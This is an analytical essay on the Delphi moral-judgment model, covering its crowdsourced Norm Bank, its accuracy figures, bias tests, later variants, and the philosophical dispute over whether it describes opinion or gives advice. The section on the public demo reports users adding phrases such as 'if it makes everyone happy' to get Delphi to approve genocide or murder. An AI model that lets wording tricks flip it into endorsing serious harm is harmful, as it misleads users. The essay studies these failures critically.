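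The dataset can record disagreement by keeping conflicting rules about the same situation, but it seldom does. *Towards Explaining Subjective Ground of Individuals on Social Media* (2022), which uses the situations from "Am I the Asshole?", reports that many have few rules and that most of those have rules supporting only one side. The researchers had to write opposing rules themselves. One would expect rules on both sides, because the people who wrote these posts were unsure whether they had done wrong.

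### Stories, insults and easy cases

For *Moral Stories* (2020), workers started from a Social Chemistry rule and wrote a situation, an intention, one action that follows the rule, one that breaks it, and the consequences of each. The character had to be able to achieve the intention through either action. For a rule about tipping, for instance, the intention might be to pay for a meal.

Workers wrote each story with one action that follows a rule and one that breaks it. The first gets the verdict "good" and the second "bad", so a mistaken rule produces two mistaken verdicts. Together, Social Chemistry's rules and the stories based on them make up about 95 percent of the Norm Bank.

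Jiang and colleagues added *Social Bias Frames* (2019) to counter racism and sexism. Its workers judged, among other things, whether online posts were offensive, whether the writer meant to offend, and which group the posts targeted. The Delphi team rephrased each post as an action and labeled it "bad" if the post had offensive or lewd implications. For example, "Posting guys, I beat cancer patients" has the verdict "It's bad". The workers judged only that the words were offensive, and the Delphi team inferred that posting them was wrong. Some people would accept that inference for a joke about beating cancer patients but not for a merely lewd one.

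*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS to test how well language models predict "widespread moral judgments". The Delphi team used only its everyday scenarios of one or two sentences, such as "I used the food with permission". ETHICS avoids disagreement by using deliberately uncontroversial scenarios and leaving out subjects like mercy killing and capital punishment. Its labels are probably a better guide to what most people think than a single worker's rule, but only on questions whose answers are already obvious to almost everyone.

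*Scruples* (2020) preserves disagreement best. It has 32,766 stories from people asking whether they were in the wrong, and 626,714 judgments of them by members of the online community. Half the stories have at least eight judgments, and the dataset includes the number of people who gave each answer, not just the majority's answer. The Delphi team didn't use these counts. They took their pairs from a separate part of *Scruples* with 10,000 dilemmas, where workers chose the less ethical of two acts. The team reversed the labels so that Delphi would learn to pick the more acceptable act, even though that act could still be wrong.

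### One rule, six training examples

One of the Delphi team's examples begins with someone "getting pissed with spontaneous change of plans". A worker's rule for this situation was that it's okay to change plans if there's a good reason. The software made several training examples from it:

| What Delphi reads | What it learns to answer |
|---|---|
| Change plans if there's a good reason | It's okay |
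| Can I change plans if there's a good reason? | It's okay |
| Change plans if there's a good reason, when getting pissed … | It's okay |
| Is changing plans if there's a good reason good, given getting pissed …? | It's okay |
| It's okay to change plans if there's a good reason | Yes, it's okay |
| It's wrong to change plans if there's a good reason | No, it's okay |

The first four examples come from Jiang and colleagues' paper and are what the team calls free-form items. The last two are yes/no items that follow the pattern of another of the paper's examples, about turning down trips. A partly automatic procedure produced items like the last one by replacing the judgment in the rule with its opposite. The software also varied grammar, punctuation and capital letters, so that Delphi would treat "eating pizza" and "ate pizza" alike.

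The worker wrote only the rule, but the negated version is a safe inference, since someone who thinks an act is okay presumably disagrees that it's wrong.

Adding the situation is riskier. In the original post, somebody is annoyed that plans have changed, but the combined sentence reads as though the annoyed person is changing them. No worker judged the combined sentence, but Delphi is still trained to answer "It's okay".

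Moral Stories has the opposite problem. Its writers judged actions within a story, but the software also produced versions without the story. If a character pays the exact bill at a restaurant and leaves, someone who accepts the rule about tipping can fairly label that "bad". When the restaurant is left out, the same label teaches Delphi that paying the exact amount you owe is bad.

Moral Stories, Social Bias Frames and ETHICS supply only a good or bad label, which the Delphi team converted to phrases such as "It's fine" or "It's bad", so the workers didn't write the verdicts Delphi learns to give. For Social Bias Frames and ETHICS, the team drew the phrases from a handwritten list.

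### How many of the 1.7 million judgments people made

There are 477,514 yes/no items and 1,164,810 free-form items. The free-form items from Social Chemistry number 971,620, which is exactly four times 242,905. So the team apparently used about 243,000 rules and wrote each one in four ways. Similar divisions work for the other sources:

| Source | Versions of each judgment | Judgments behind them |
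|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | Up to 6 | 242,905 |
| Moral Stories | 6 | 24,000 |
| Social Bias Frames | 2 | 14,121 |
| ETHICS | 2 | 10,474 |
| Total | | 291,500 |

By this estimate, people directly made about 18 percent of the 1.64 million judgments, and software derived the rest. Including the Scruples pairs would hardly change the share. Jiang and colleagues describe the conversion openly but don't give a figure.

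The extra versions are there because users phrase things in many ways, and a model that has seen only statements may handle questions poorly. But the versions don't add any opinions. Even among 1.7 million labels, a mistake in a Social Chemistry rule doesn't cancel out the way independent mistakes might, because the software copies it into as many as six items that all agree with one another.

### Who speaks for general society

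In the yes/no items, the label is supposed to show whether "general society" agrees with a statement. In practice, the software marks a worker's rule as accepted by society and the negated rule as rejected.

Some of the labels are odd. To compare Delphi with GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, the team showed GPT-3 up to 30 items at a time, drawn at random from the training data. These items include the judgments that society agrees "it's always good to follow someone's advice" and that friends are expected to lie and tell each other they look good. In a free-form item, the label for being grateful for a gift is "It's bad". It isn't clear whether a worker or the software made this mistake, but a second opinion would probably have caught it.

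Social Chemistry's workers estimated how many people share each belief. Jiang and colleagues don't mention using these estimates. Each is only one person's guess, but they would at least have separated the rules that workers thought nearly everyone accepts from those they thought eccentric.

The earlier version of the Delphi paper refers to a "gold standard built from majority vote" in the test set. That description fits one of the team's checks, in which three people rated each of Delphi's answers and the majority decided, but not most of the Social Chemistry labels, which each came from one person.

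The team did keep disagreement when they trained an improved model, Delphi+. They selected 78,131 queries that the public had typed into the demo, many of them about gender, race or other social identities. At least three workers reviewed Delphi's answer to each query and corrected it if they thought it was wrong. When workers gave different answers, the team put all of them in the training data. This records opinion better than a single label does. But the workers started from Delphi's answer, just as Moral Machine users started from sliders the software had already set, and some may have left it unchanged.

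### When "you should" counts as "it's okay"

Free-form items from Social Chemistry have three possible labels: positive, discretionary and negative. The main accuracy score merges positive with discretionary, so it tests only whether Delphi can tell negative items from the rest. Merging the two labels raises accuracy from about 80 to 93 percent.

Jiang and colleagues explain that the line between "good" and "discretionary" is often unclear. Eating apples is good, for example, but has little moral weight, so "discretionary" is also a reasonable label. A score that merges the two also suits the other three sources, which have only two labels.

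The team scored Delphi's written verdicts in a similar way. They sorted about 1,000 phrases into positive and negative, which covered 98 percent of the verdicts in the Norm Bank. "It's good", "you should" and "it's okay" all count as positive. If the label for "giving a kidney to a stranger" is "It's okay" and Delphi answers "You should", the scoring treats this as a match, although the first means that donating is acceptable and the second means that one ought to do it.

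The negative class is just as broad. Jiang and colleagues include violations of both moral norms and social conventions, citing moral psychologists who argue that there is no coherent distinction between the two. Running a blender at five in the morning therefore gets the same label as killing a bear to please a child. The written verdicts, "rude" and "wrong", differ, but the team counts them as the same answer when scoring.

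The merged score may be enough for a designer who only wants to stop a machine from doing bad things. It is much less useful for judging whether Delphi would make a good adviser, because people who ask for advice often want to know whether something is required or only allowed.

### 137 people and their neighbours

The diagram of Delphi in the 2025 paper describes the Norm Bank as "1.7M people's ethical judgements", where 1.7M is the number of judgements, not people. 137 workers made Social Chemistry, one of the Norm Bank's sources, averaging more than 2,000 rules each.

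The original papers describe the workers for three of the sources:

| | Social Chemistry | Moral Stories | Social Bias Frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 55% | 49% | 55% |
| White | 89% | 77% | 82% |
| Black | 7% | 6% | 4% |
| Age | 39% in their thirties | 35% in their thirties | 36 on average |
| Education | 44% had a bachelor's degree | 42% had a bachelor's degree and 11% a graduate degree | Not given |
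| Country | 94% had spent at least ten years in the US | 98.5% in the US | Not given |

There are no such figures for ETHICS or Scruples. The public version of Social Chemistry doesn't include the workers' demographics either, so *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* uses data requested from the dataset's creators. With only the public data, no one can check whether, for example, older and younger workers wrote different rules.

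The Moral Machine team reweighted its American respondents to correct for a lopsided sample. That would be difficult here because the group is much smaller. Seven percent of the 137 people were Black, so the rules of nine or ten people would have to represent the views of every Black American.

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the Norm Bank reflects "a limited slice" of the population, educated white crowdworkers in the United States, and encourage others to collect judgments from around the world.

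The team don't necessarily endorse the judgments, and in the earlier version of the paper they add that they didn't tailor the contents to their own values. This is true of individual labels, which they didn't change, but less true of their choice of data, since they included Social Bias Frames to make Delphi less racist and sexist. In the 2025 paper, they concede that some value-laden choices were unavoidable.

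The wording also became more modest between versions. The earlier version describes the Norm Bank as "representative of people's morality and ethics", while the 2025 paper describes it as representing "particular participants' moral judgements". The earlier version reports that Delphi "predicts the correct judgment" 92.8 percent of the time. The 2025 paper reports this figure as the rate at which Delphi's predictions match the crowdworkers' labels, although the same sentence still describes the other language models as making "correct predictions".

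## What Delphi learned and how it was tested

Delphi began as T5, a Google language model that treats every task as turning one text into another. Jiang and colleagues used the version with 11 billion parameters, the internal numbers that change during training. Three of the researchers had already helped train it on six sets of common-sense questions, which produced a model named UNICORN. The team then trained UNICORN on the Norm Bank, going through the data four times in about 72 hours.

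The team expected training on common-sense questions to help because moral judgments depend on facts about the world. For example, judging whether it's okay to tell a child to touch a socket with a coin requires knowing that live wires are dangerous. But the common-sense questions made almost no measurable difference. Plain T5, trained on the Norm Bank without those questions, distinguished negative free-form items from the rest 93.3 percent of the time, compared with 93.5 percent for Delphi. A smaller T5 scored 91.5 percent.

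Delphi accepts a description of an act, a question about an act, or a statement. It returns one of the labels it learned from the Norm Bank and a short phrase. For the statement "women cannot be scientists", the phrase is "no, women can". Driving a friend to the airport without bringing your license gets the phrase "it is irresponsible".

### Where the 92.8 percent comes from

The team kept part of the Norm Bank out of training and used it to test Delphi. Software compared Delphi's outputs with the crowdworkers' labels. The team also drew 1,000 free-form and 1,000 yes/no items at random and asked three new crowdworkers whether each of Delphi's written verdicts was plausible, taking the majority answer. These raters accepted 91.2 percent of the free-form verdicts and 94.3 percent of the yes/no verdicts. The headline figure of 92.8 percent is the average of the two.

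The preprint by Jiang and colleagues gives the separate scores, in percent:

| | Delphi | GPT-3 with 30 examples | GPT-3 with no examples | Always giving the most common label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form: label matches, three options | 80.4 | 49.9 | 41.7 | 40.6 |
| Free-form: label matches, two options | 93.5 | 68.9 | 52.3 | 66.1 |
| Free-form: written verdict is positive or negative as it should be | 94.6 | 78.8 | – | – |
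| Free-form: raters accept the written verdict | 91.2 | 83.9 | – | – |
| Yes/no: label matches | 98.0 | 82.2 | 68.1 | 50.0 |
| Yes/no: raters accept the written verdict | 94.3 | 81.6 | – | – |

The 92.8 percent figure is the share of Delphi's verdicts that other crowdworkers found acceptable. The 2025 paper incorrectly describes it as the share that matched the labels. The crowdworkers accepted slightly fewer verdicts than the software counted as matching the labels, even though they could accept a plausible answer that differed from the label. A second worker would probably have rejected some of the labels.

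In the 2025 paper, the team compares Delphi's 92.8 percent with 60.2 for GPT-3 without examples, 82.8 for GPT-3 with examples, and 79.4 and 79.5 for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both without examples. The 60.2 isn't directly comparable because it is the average of GPT-3's two-option label scores (52.3 and 68.1), which involved no raters. On the same measure Delphi would get about 96, so the comparison understates its lead over GPT-3 without examples.

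The method also put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. When GPT-3 was given no examples, the team attached a description of each possible label to the item and took the combination to which GPT-3 assigned the highest probability, instead of asking it for a verdict. On free-form items with two options, this did worse than always giving the most common label.

GPT-3 improved a great deal with 30 examples in its prompt. Delphi still led it by 16 points when software checked whether free-form verdicts were positive or negative, but by only 7 when people judged the verdicts. So part of Delphi's lead seems to come from knowing the Norm Bank's conventions, such as when to call something "discretionary", which a model that has seen few or no examples can't know. Unfamiliarity with these conventions may also partly explain GPT-4's 79.5 percent. GPT-3 dates from 2020 and GPT-4 from 2023, so the figures don't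 show whether Delphi's special training would beat a current model.

The scores are good evidence that Delphi can predict how crowdworkers react to short descriptions of everyday acts that it hasn't seen before, but not that those reactions are right. The test is also weaker in one respect than an ordinary test of prediction. The raters came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdwork website that also supplied workers for some of the original datasets, and the team didn't record who they were. If the raters share a blind spot with the people who wrote the labels, Delphi scores well by reproducing it. Discover Magazine's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* (2021) calls Delphi "remarkably virtuous" because it agrees with people, but the score doesn't support that conclusion.

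### Most of the accuracy from a thousandth of the data

Jiang and colleagues tested how much the size of the Norm Bank mattered by training a model on random fractions of it. The model reached 86.9 percent accuracy with 0.1 percent of the training data, roughly 1,500 items, and 93.2 percent with all of it. According to the preprint, this model was the smaller T5, not Delphi itself.

The other 99.9 percent of the data added only about six points. Perhaps T5 had already learned most of what people approve and disapprove of from ordinary text, and needed only a few examples to learn how to express it in the Norm Bank's format. Or perhaps most of the items are easy, and a model can get them right from words like "stealing" and "helping". Either way, the result is hard to reconcile with the team's conclusion that language models learn only "minimal knowledge about human morality" by default. GPT-3's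 input limit allowed at most 30 examples, so nobody knows how it would have done with 1,500.

The kind of training example mattered as well as the number. The team trained one model only on acts without context, such as "speaking", which make up about 7 percent of the data. They trained another on a random 1 percent of the data, which included acts in context, such as "speaking loudly in a library". The second model had about a seventh as many examples but was more accurate, at 89.7 percent against 87.1.

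### Killing a bear to save a child

Everyday moral judgments are hard because a detail can reverse them. To test how Delphi handles context, the team wrote 259 situations by starting from simple acts and changing the circumstances. Delphi labels killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. Its judgment of mowing the lawn late at night is negative, but not if you live in the middle of nowhere. It also handles idioms, giving positive judgments for hitting the brakes and hitting the hay but not for hitting the roof.

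Delphi was right on 88.7 percent of the 259 test cases, compared with 75.4 percent for GPT-3 given three examples and 72.6 percent for GPT-3 given thirty. The team reports a lead of 16.1 points, which is over the thirty-example version; the lead over the three-example version is 13.3 points. GPT-3 tended to stick to its first verdict as the context grew more complicated, and it sometimes made serious errors, such as approving of exploding a nuclear bomb to save your child.

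The team also checked whether adding a detail moved Delphi's verdict in the same direction as people's. The direction matched every time, and the size of the change also matched in 74.5 percent of cases. This is impressive, though a verdict can move in the right direction and still be wrong, and the team chose which details to vary. Delphi also failed on cases outside this set. According to Discover Magazine, the team admitted in the first version of the paper that Delphi struggled with unlawful acts, for instance with the idea that being in a hurry never excuses running a red light.

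Other experiments suggest that Delphi learned more than the Norm Bank's format. The team gave Delphi, UNICORN and plain T5 just 100 new examples of each of several tasks. On a task from the ETHICS dataset that tests reasoning about duties and exceptions, Delphi got every question right in 49.6 percent of the question groups, compared with 24.7 percent for UNICORN and 16.9 percent for T5. Delphi was also better at spotting hate speech, although the offensive posts in the Norm Bank gave it an advantage there.

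The team then used Delphi to steer a program that writes five-sentence stories. The program proposed five versions of the next sentence, and the team used Delphi's scores to choose one. Without Delphi, the program wrote one story in which a mother had been married to her son for many years. Raters thought the stories steered by Delphi turned out better for the characters than stories steered towards cheerful sentences (64.2 against 51.0), and the writing was about as good.

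### Thirty-eight rights for 213 kinds of people

The team expected that a model trained on crowdworkers' judgments would also learn their prejudices. To measure this, they took 38 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, such as "poor people have the right to own property", and tried each one with 213 identities, from nationalities to personality types, for a total of 8,094 statements. They counted an error whenever Delphi's answer denied a group a right.

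Delphi failed on 1.3 percent, or about 105 statements. The errors weren't spread evenly:

- For socioeconomic groups the rate was 6.07 percent, with poor, homeless and lower-class people worst affected.
- For continents and regions of origin, including the Middle East and Africa, it was 2.96 percent.
- For countries of origin, including North Korea, Iran and China, it was 1.81 percent.
- For gender, sexual orientation and personality, it was zero.

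The overall rate therefore depends on how many identities of each kind the team put on the list. Delphi also denied some rights to wealthy, beautiful and non-disabled people, though less often. The team argues that people seldom mention such traits except to criticise privilege, so the words appear mostly in negative contexts in the training data.

When the team changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the failures fell from 1.3 to 0.2 percent, or about 16 statements. This suggests that many of the original errors came from ambiguous wording rather than contempt. The statement that people from North Korea have the right to some freedom, for example, can be read as a possibly false claim about North Korean law. Some errors remained, again for homeless people and North Koreans, and the team attributes these to biases in the data.

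The team, not crowdworkers, set the standard for this test. They assumed that everyone should have every right in the Declaration and that any disagreement is evidence of bias. If most workers doubted that homeless people have a particular right, a model that predicted this would do well on the Norm Bank and badly here. I think few readers would object to this standard, but it means the team didn't treat the crowd's opinion as the final authority on what Delphi should say.

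The evidence on how well Delphi handles cultural differences consists of examples, not measurements. Delphi correctly predicts that greeting people with a kiss on the cheek is normal in France and rude in Vietnam. But it also predicts that eating with your left hand is normal in India and Sri Lanka, where many people find it unclean and offensive. That prediction would be right for the United States, as one would expect from a model whose labels came almost entirely from Americans.

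### More answers from the crowd

The two repairs the team tried follow an idea from the philosopher John Rawls. In 1951 he proposed finding the patterns in many people's judgments of particular cases, which is roughly what training Delphi does. By 1971 he had come to think that moral theory must "work from both ends", so that principles and judgments can correct each other.

Delphi+, a modest improvement on Delphi, was trained on corrected answers to 78,131 public queries. About 13,000 of the queries concerned gender, 16,000 race and 30,000 other identities. One of the topics was "black people walking towards you at night". On the human-rights statements, errors fell from 1.3 to 0.7 percent with the original wording and from 0.2 to 0.1 percent when the statements were reworded with "should". Accuracy on the Norm Bank hardly changed.

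The team presents this as an approximation to working from principles, because they chose the queries to fill gaps. But the crowd still supplied every answer, so the only principle was the team's view of which subjects Delphi needed more data on. The approach helped because the workers mostly gave fair answers when asked directly.

### Ten rules and a vote

The other repair, Delphi-Hybrid, adds rules that the crowd didn't write. The team took ten from the philosopher Bernard Gert, including bans on killing, causing pain and deceiving. They say that this isn't an endorsement and that other rules would do. The system handles a description such as "performing genocide if it creates jobs" in five steps:

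1. GPT-3 rewrites the description in other words, and software splits the original into its parts.
2. Delphi judges the original, the paraphrases and the parts.
3. Another language model lists likely causes and effects of the act. Software searches these for words linked to Gert's rules, and each rule yields a verdict of its own.
4. Software marks the pairs of verdicts that contradict one another and decides which verdicts to drop.
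5. The majority of the remaining verdicts decides the answer.

In step 4, the system chooses which verdicts to keep by solving a constrained optimisation problem, which means that it searches for the set with the highest score under fixed conditions. Each verdict it keeps adds 3 points if it is Delphi's verdict on the original or a paraphrase, and 1 point if it is Delphi's verdict on a part or a rule's verdict. Each contradiction it removes by dropping at least one of the conflicting verdicts adds 1 point.

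Suppose Delphi calls the genocide sentence okay, two paraphrases of it wrong, "performing genocide" wrong and "creating jobs" good. The rule against killing also yields "wrong", and the software marks a contradiction between "okay" and each of the four "wrong" verdicts. Keeping all six verdicts earns 3 + 3 + 3 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 12. Dropping "okay" earns 9 for the other verdicts and 4 for the contradictions, for a total of 13, the highest possible. "Wrong" then wins the vote four to one.

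Now suppose that Delphi calls both paraphrases okay too. That makes three verdicts of "okay", worth 9 points, against two of "wrong", worth 2. The system scores best by dropping the two, including the one from the rule against killing, so it approves of genocide. In the real system each rule can yield several verdicts, so the rules carry more weight than in this example. But they still work as extra votes, and they are outvoted if Delphi makes the same mistake in enough wordings.

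Jiang and colleagues report that the hybrid was 3.7 percent more accurate than Delphi on morally charged queries from the public that Delphi found difficult, and 2.0 percent less accurate on a sample of the Norm Bank. The gain is small for the added complexity, but the hybrid also lets a user trace which verdicts produced an answer, which is impossible with Delphi alone. A majority vote of five crowdworkers determined the correct answers in the test on public queries, so that test checked whether rules from outside the crowd made a model trained on one crowd's judgments agree more with another crowd.

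A later paper, *Are You the A-hole?*, takes the same kind of optimisation further. It treats the comments on a post as testimony to weigh, and uses a solver to find the verdict that best fits the reasons they give. Across 600 disputed cases, this overturned 62 percent of the most popular verdicts. Independent human evaluators agreed with 86 percent of the results, so this method is also judged by whether people agree with it.

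### Giving Delphi a morality questionnaire

The tests so far show which acts Delphi approves of. In *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022) investigated whether any general principles lay behind its verdicts by giving the updated public demo three questionnaires that psychologists use on people.

Delphi can't answer on a scale from 1 to 7, so the researchers wrote several prompts for each item and counted how many answers agreed with the principle behind it. For religious tradition, the ten prompts included "An action can never be wrong if it is a religious tradition" and "Whether an action is a religious tradition is not relevant to moral judgment". Delphi's answers scored 3.5 out of 10.

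| Questionnaire | What it measures | Delphi's result |
|---|---|---|
| Community, Autonomy and Divinity Scale | Whether people ground morality in individual rights, in community or in religion and purity | Autonomy first, then divinity, then community |
| Moral Foundations Questionnaire | The weight people give to care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity | Care and fairness highest, loyalty lowest |
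| Oxford Utilitarianism Scale | Whether everyone's welfare counts equally, and whether harming some people is acceptable for a greater good | Full agreement that welfare counts equally, no agreement with harming people for a greater good |

Fraser and colleagues conclude that Delphi's principles resemble those of young, liberal, highly educated Westerners, the sort of people who wrote most of the labels. The match is plausible but rests on several inferences. None of the datasets recorded the workers' politics, so Fraser and colleagues inferred that they were liberal from studies of Mechanical Turk workers in general. They also compared Delphi's answers to reworded prompts with published findings about people who had answered the original questionnaires.

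Delphi's verdicts on particular cases fit the principles less well. Since it had rejected harming some people for a greater good, Fraser and colleagues expected it to reject diverting a runaway streetcar from five workers to one, but it answered "It's ok". It did reject pushing a large man off a bridge to stop the streetcar, and it rejected the sacrifice in eight other dilemmas. The researchers also expected a model that gives the most weight to autonomy to tolerate acts that are disgusting but harm nobody, such as a family eating their dog after a car has killed it. Delphi judged all five such acts to be wrong.

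They then tested Delphi on 16 breaches of convention, which people in an earlier study had rated as hardly wrong, at 0.2 on average on a scale from 0 to 4. Delphi called 11 of them wrong, including putting ketchup all over a chicken Caesar salad, and called none discretionary. This is to be expected, because the Norm Bank uses the same labels for manners and morals.

Delphi's answers also depended on wording. It disagreed with both the claim that an action can never be wrong if it conforms to society's traditions and the claim that such an action may be wrong. People also contradict themselves, but Fraser and colleagues borrow Jaques's point that an algorithm is a policy, and we expect policies to be more consistent than people.

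A single verdict also doesn't show how divided people are. An early version of the demo answered "Aborting a baby" with "It's murder", and the version that Fraser and colleagues tested answered "It's acceptable". They cite a 2021 poll in which 59 percent of Americans wanted abortion to be legal in all or most cases and 39 percent wanted it illegal. The poll was about legality, which isn't quite the same as morality, but either of Delphi's answers would leave out the views of tens of millions of people.

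The range of opinion more likely disappeared because of who the workers were and how training handles disagreement than because dataset builders averaged several workers' answers into one label. Fraser and colleagues presume averaging was the cause, but it can't be the main one, because most of the labels came from a single worker. If a model sees similar acts with conflicting labels and has to give one answer, it does best by giving the more common one. Training can therefore produce something like a majority vote even without several workers labeling the same act.

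## The dispute over whether Delphi describes opinion or gives moral advice

Most people encountered Delphi through Ask Delphi, a website that the Allen Institute for AI (AI2) opened to the public on 14 October 2021, and never saw its test scores.

Downes (2021), who tried Delphi three days after its launch, reports in *Ask Delphi* that the site called it "a computational model for descriptive ethics". But the answers had no such label. According to a post on Tony Picciano's blog, someone who asked about having an abortion got the answer "Delphi says: you should".

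### Three million questions

Visitors soon found that they could get almost any verdict by adding a few words. Many examples appear in The Verge's *The AI oracle of Delphi uses the problems of Reddit* (2021):

- Delphi called drunk driving wrong, but accepted "having a few beers while driving because it hurts no-one".
- It approved of eating babies if you are "really, really hungry".
- It approved of anything up to genocide "if it makes everyone happy".
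- It called making pancakes rude if you did it "without apologizing".

AI Weirdness' *Stealing a giraffe from the zoo?* reported that Delphi approved of murder when the phrase "if I really want to" was added. Delphi also approved a white supremacist slogan and rated being straight as more morally acceptable than being gay. That rating came from a feature for comparing two statements, which AI2 later removed.

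Most of these answers are morally wrong and also misdescribe what people think. Hardly any crowdworker thinks genocide is fine if it makes everyone happy, so Delphi was failing at its intended task of describing people's judgments. The comparison of straight and gay people is harder to classify, because some of the people whose writing or judgments Delphi learned from may agree with it.

The site gave each answer a link for sharing it on Twitter, and people shared the silliest ones. But the problem went beyond those answers. GeekWire's *Teaching artificial intelligence right from wrong* reports that Delphi agreed with human norms 92.1 percent of the time in the lab and a little over 80 percent in public use. The site received 3 million different queries in a few weeks, so at that rate several hundred thousand answers were wrong. Some of the drop is to be expected when visitors try to trip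 a system up.

Yejin Choi, who led the research at AI2, told GeekWire that it was "an irrational response" to think Delphi was meant to become a moral authority. She compared training it to teaching a child right from wrong, which doesn't make the child an authority. Her team nonetheless added filters to correct the output, and AI2 began changing how it reviews programs before public release.

In Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, the philosophers Colin Allen and Brett Karlan describe the other changes to Delphi. The researchers added a disclaimer within days, followed by terms and conditions with three boxes to tick. By version 1.0.4, Delphi no longer gave some of its strangest answers, including one that condemned violently mashing potatoes for your children. In a blog post, the researchers admitted mistakes and said they were surprised by how hard people had tried to expose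 Delphi's limits. Allen and Karlan think the researchers should have expected this, since Microsoft had withdrawn its chatbot Tay within 24 hours because of its racist and sexist tweets.

AI2 also changed the site's wording so that Delphi "speculates" rather than "says", and added a warning that its outputs "should not be used for advice for humans". By January 2022, each answer came with a note that Delphi had extrapolated it "from a survey of US crowd workers", according to Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?* (2022).

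By then the press had presented Delphi as a source of moral advice, as in Futurism's *Scientists Built an AI to Give Ethical Advice* (2021). AI2's own publicity did little to correct this misreading. Its December newsletter described Delphi as "capable of suggesting moral judgments about any situation a user describes" (AI2, 2021).

Zeerak Talat, a researcher who works on language technology, first saw the demo on 16 October, according to a later joint talk by the two sides, *On the Outcomes of Scientific Disagreements on Machine Morality* (Jiang and Talat, 2023). Talat and five colleagues released a draft response, *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), on 7 November. The final version is *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022). They argue that a system of this kind would be "unsafe at any accuracy", and they pay little attention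 to Delphi's silly answers.

### Whether common opinion can stand in for ethics

If Delphi worked perfectly, it would give the same spread of answers as a poll of the people who labeled its data, taken when they labeled it. Talat and colleagues argue that this still wouldn't be a system of ethics. They consider it a category error to treat morality like the weight of an ox, which can be estimated by averaging a crowd's guesses.

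They also point out that common opinion can be unjust. In parts of Europe, most people hold prejudices against Roma, and slavery and the persecution of gay people once had wide support. Both lost support because some people argued against them, whereas a model trained on existing judgments only repeats those judgments. The researchers call the result "populism without democracy", since it appeals to the majority without giving anyone a vote or a chance to object.

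These arguments are slightly at odds. Saying that the defenders of slavery were mistaken implies that the right answer didn't depend on what people believed at the time. But Talat and colleagues also describe ethics as something that societies continually form through debate, which suggests that the answer does depend on people. The two views are compatible if debate is how people discover their mistakes. But then a crowd's opinion could still be some evidence about the answer, and the comparison with the ox isn't as hopeless as they suggest.

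The Delphi team agreed with part of this criticism from the start. In the first preprint, *Delphi* (2021), they wrote that it was "neither reasonable nor tenable" to base ethical judgments on one universal set of precepts. In the 2025 paper, Jiang and colleagues concede that a model like theirs can inherit prejudices that crowdworkers share, and that morality is "neither monolithic nor static". But they still defend the approach, citing research in law, anthropology, psychology and philosophy which finds that people's moral systems have a lot in common. They hope that AI systems can learn these shared principles. This is a decent reply for murder or theft, but a weaker one for slavery, which a great many societies accepted.

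Jiang herself went further in the 2023 talk, saying that current AI methods "wash out variation" in people's moral judgments. Suppose one person thinks it's bad to lie to protect a friend's feelings because lying is dishonest, and another thinks it's good because it's kind. Averaging their answers gives "neutral", which is also the result for wearing a blue shirt, where nobody minds either way.

Her group's next system, Kaleido, lists the values, rights and duties that bear on an act and predicts whether each one supports or opposes it. Honesty opposes the lie, for example, and well-being supports it. Kaleido's training data came from OpenAI's GPT-4 instead of a crowd, so it may have GPT-4's biases. But the team asked 613 people from varied backgrounds to check a sample of the values, and they agreed with 83 percent of them. The team didn't design Kaleido to give a verdict, which looks like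 a concession to the critics. Talat's half of the talk also points to it.

### Whether "it's wrong" can be a description

Second, Talat and colleagues claim that Delphi can't be a descriptive model, whatever its makers call it. Calling an act wrong means saying that people shouldn't do it, so in their view, a program that produces such sentences sets norms regardless of context.

Those who read Delphi as giving moral advice find support in the preprint, where the team wanted to give machines a "moral textbook" and suggested that Delphi could reason about equity and inclusion. Reporting opinions doesn't require a textbook. If the aim was to describe people's views, the team should also have shown that Delphi does this better than existing methods such as surveys and experiments. The preprint also praises the Norm Bank for containing diverse judgments. Conflicting answers are expected in a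 survey, but a system of ethics built from them would contradict itself.

The team replies that Delphi predicts what people would say. In the 2025 paper, they add that Delphi "certainly is not ready" to be an authoritative guide to everyday decisions. They leave theorists and society to debate whether a better successor might one day give advice.

I think Talat and colleagues overstate the point about context. When you read in a guidebook that it's rude to leave chopsticks standing upright in a bowl of rice, you take this as information about Japan, even though the sentence looks normative, because you know where it comes from and what it's for. Delphi's visitors got none of this context from the wording "Delphi says: you should", but the note about US crowdworkers provided some. So the changes to the website did more to answer this objection than anything in the preprint.

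Describing Delphi as a predictor of opinion doesn't completely settle the dispute, because the team also wanted machines to act on its verdicts. Nautilus quotes Jiang on Twitter about "endowing machines with the ability to make moral decisions in real-world situations". When Delphi steers the story-writing program, a low score removes a sentence, so the score works as an instruction even if it began as a prediction of opinion. Choi's comparison with children has the same problem, because parents who teach a child that stealing is wrong aren't training the child to predict what the neighbours think of stealing. The 2025 paper therefore drops the idea that Delphi can advise people now, but keeps the idea that its verdicts can guide other software.

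A recent study in the journal Interaction Studies tested how people take Delphi's answers. Participants put moral questions to Delphi, either on a website or through a humanlike robot. They rated both versions highly for moral competence and considered them trustworthy, but they criticized Delphi for not justifying its verdicts and were hesitant about relying on such systems in the future.

These ratings suggest that participants saw Delphi as a judge, because it would be odd to call an opinion poll morally competent. But the researchers asked them to rate its morality, which may have led them to see it that way. The hesitation is reassuring, but it may not protect people much. Scientific American's *Please Don't Take Moral Advice from ChatGPT* reports on an experiment in which a different language model's messages influenced people more than they realised.

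### Whose judgments, and judgments of what

Talat and colleagues object that the workers behind Delphi's data were, as far as is known, mostly white Americans. They also question what the workers and the model were judging. Delphi answers "It's bad" to drinking soy milk if you're allergic to soy, which is sensible advice but hardly a moral judgment. It answers "you shouldn't" both to drinking coffee if you're Mormon and to drinking coffee if you're pregnant, although the first is a religious rule and the second is medical advice.

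Some critics of Delphi think short descriptions are a poor substitute for real situations. The answer to "should I do my homework?" depends on whether the question is about your wishes, your goals or the school's rules, and only the last could be an ethical question. They cite an experiment in which people resolved moral dilemmas differently when they acted them out in virtual reality than when they read them. No one knows what a representative sample of all morally relevant situations would look like either, so it's hard to say what the Norm Bank is a sample of.

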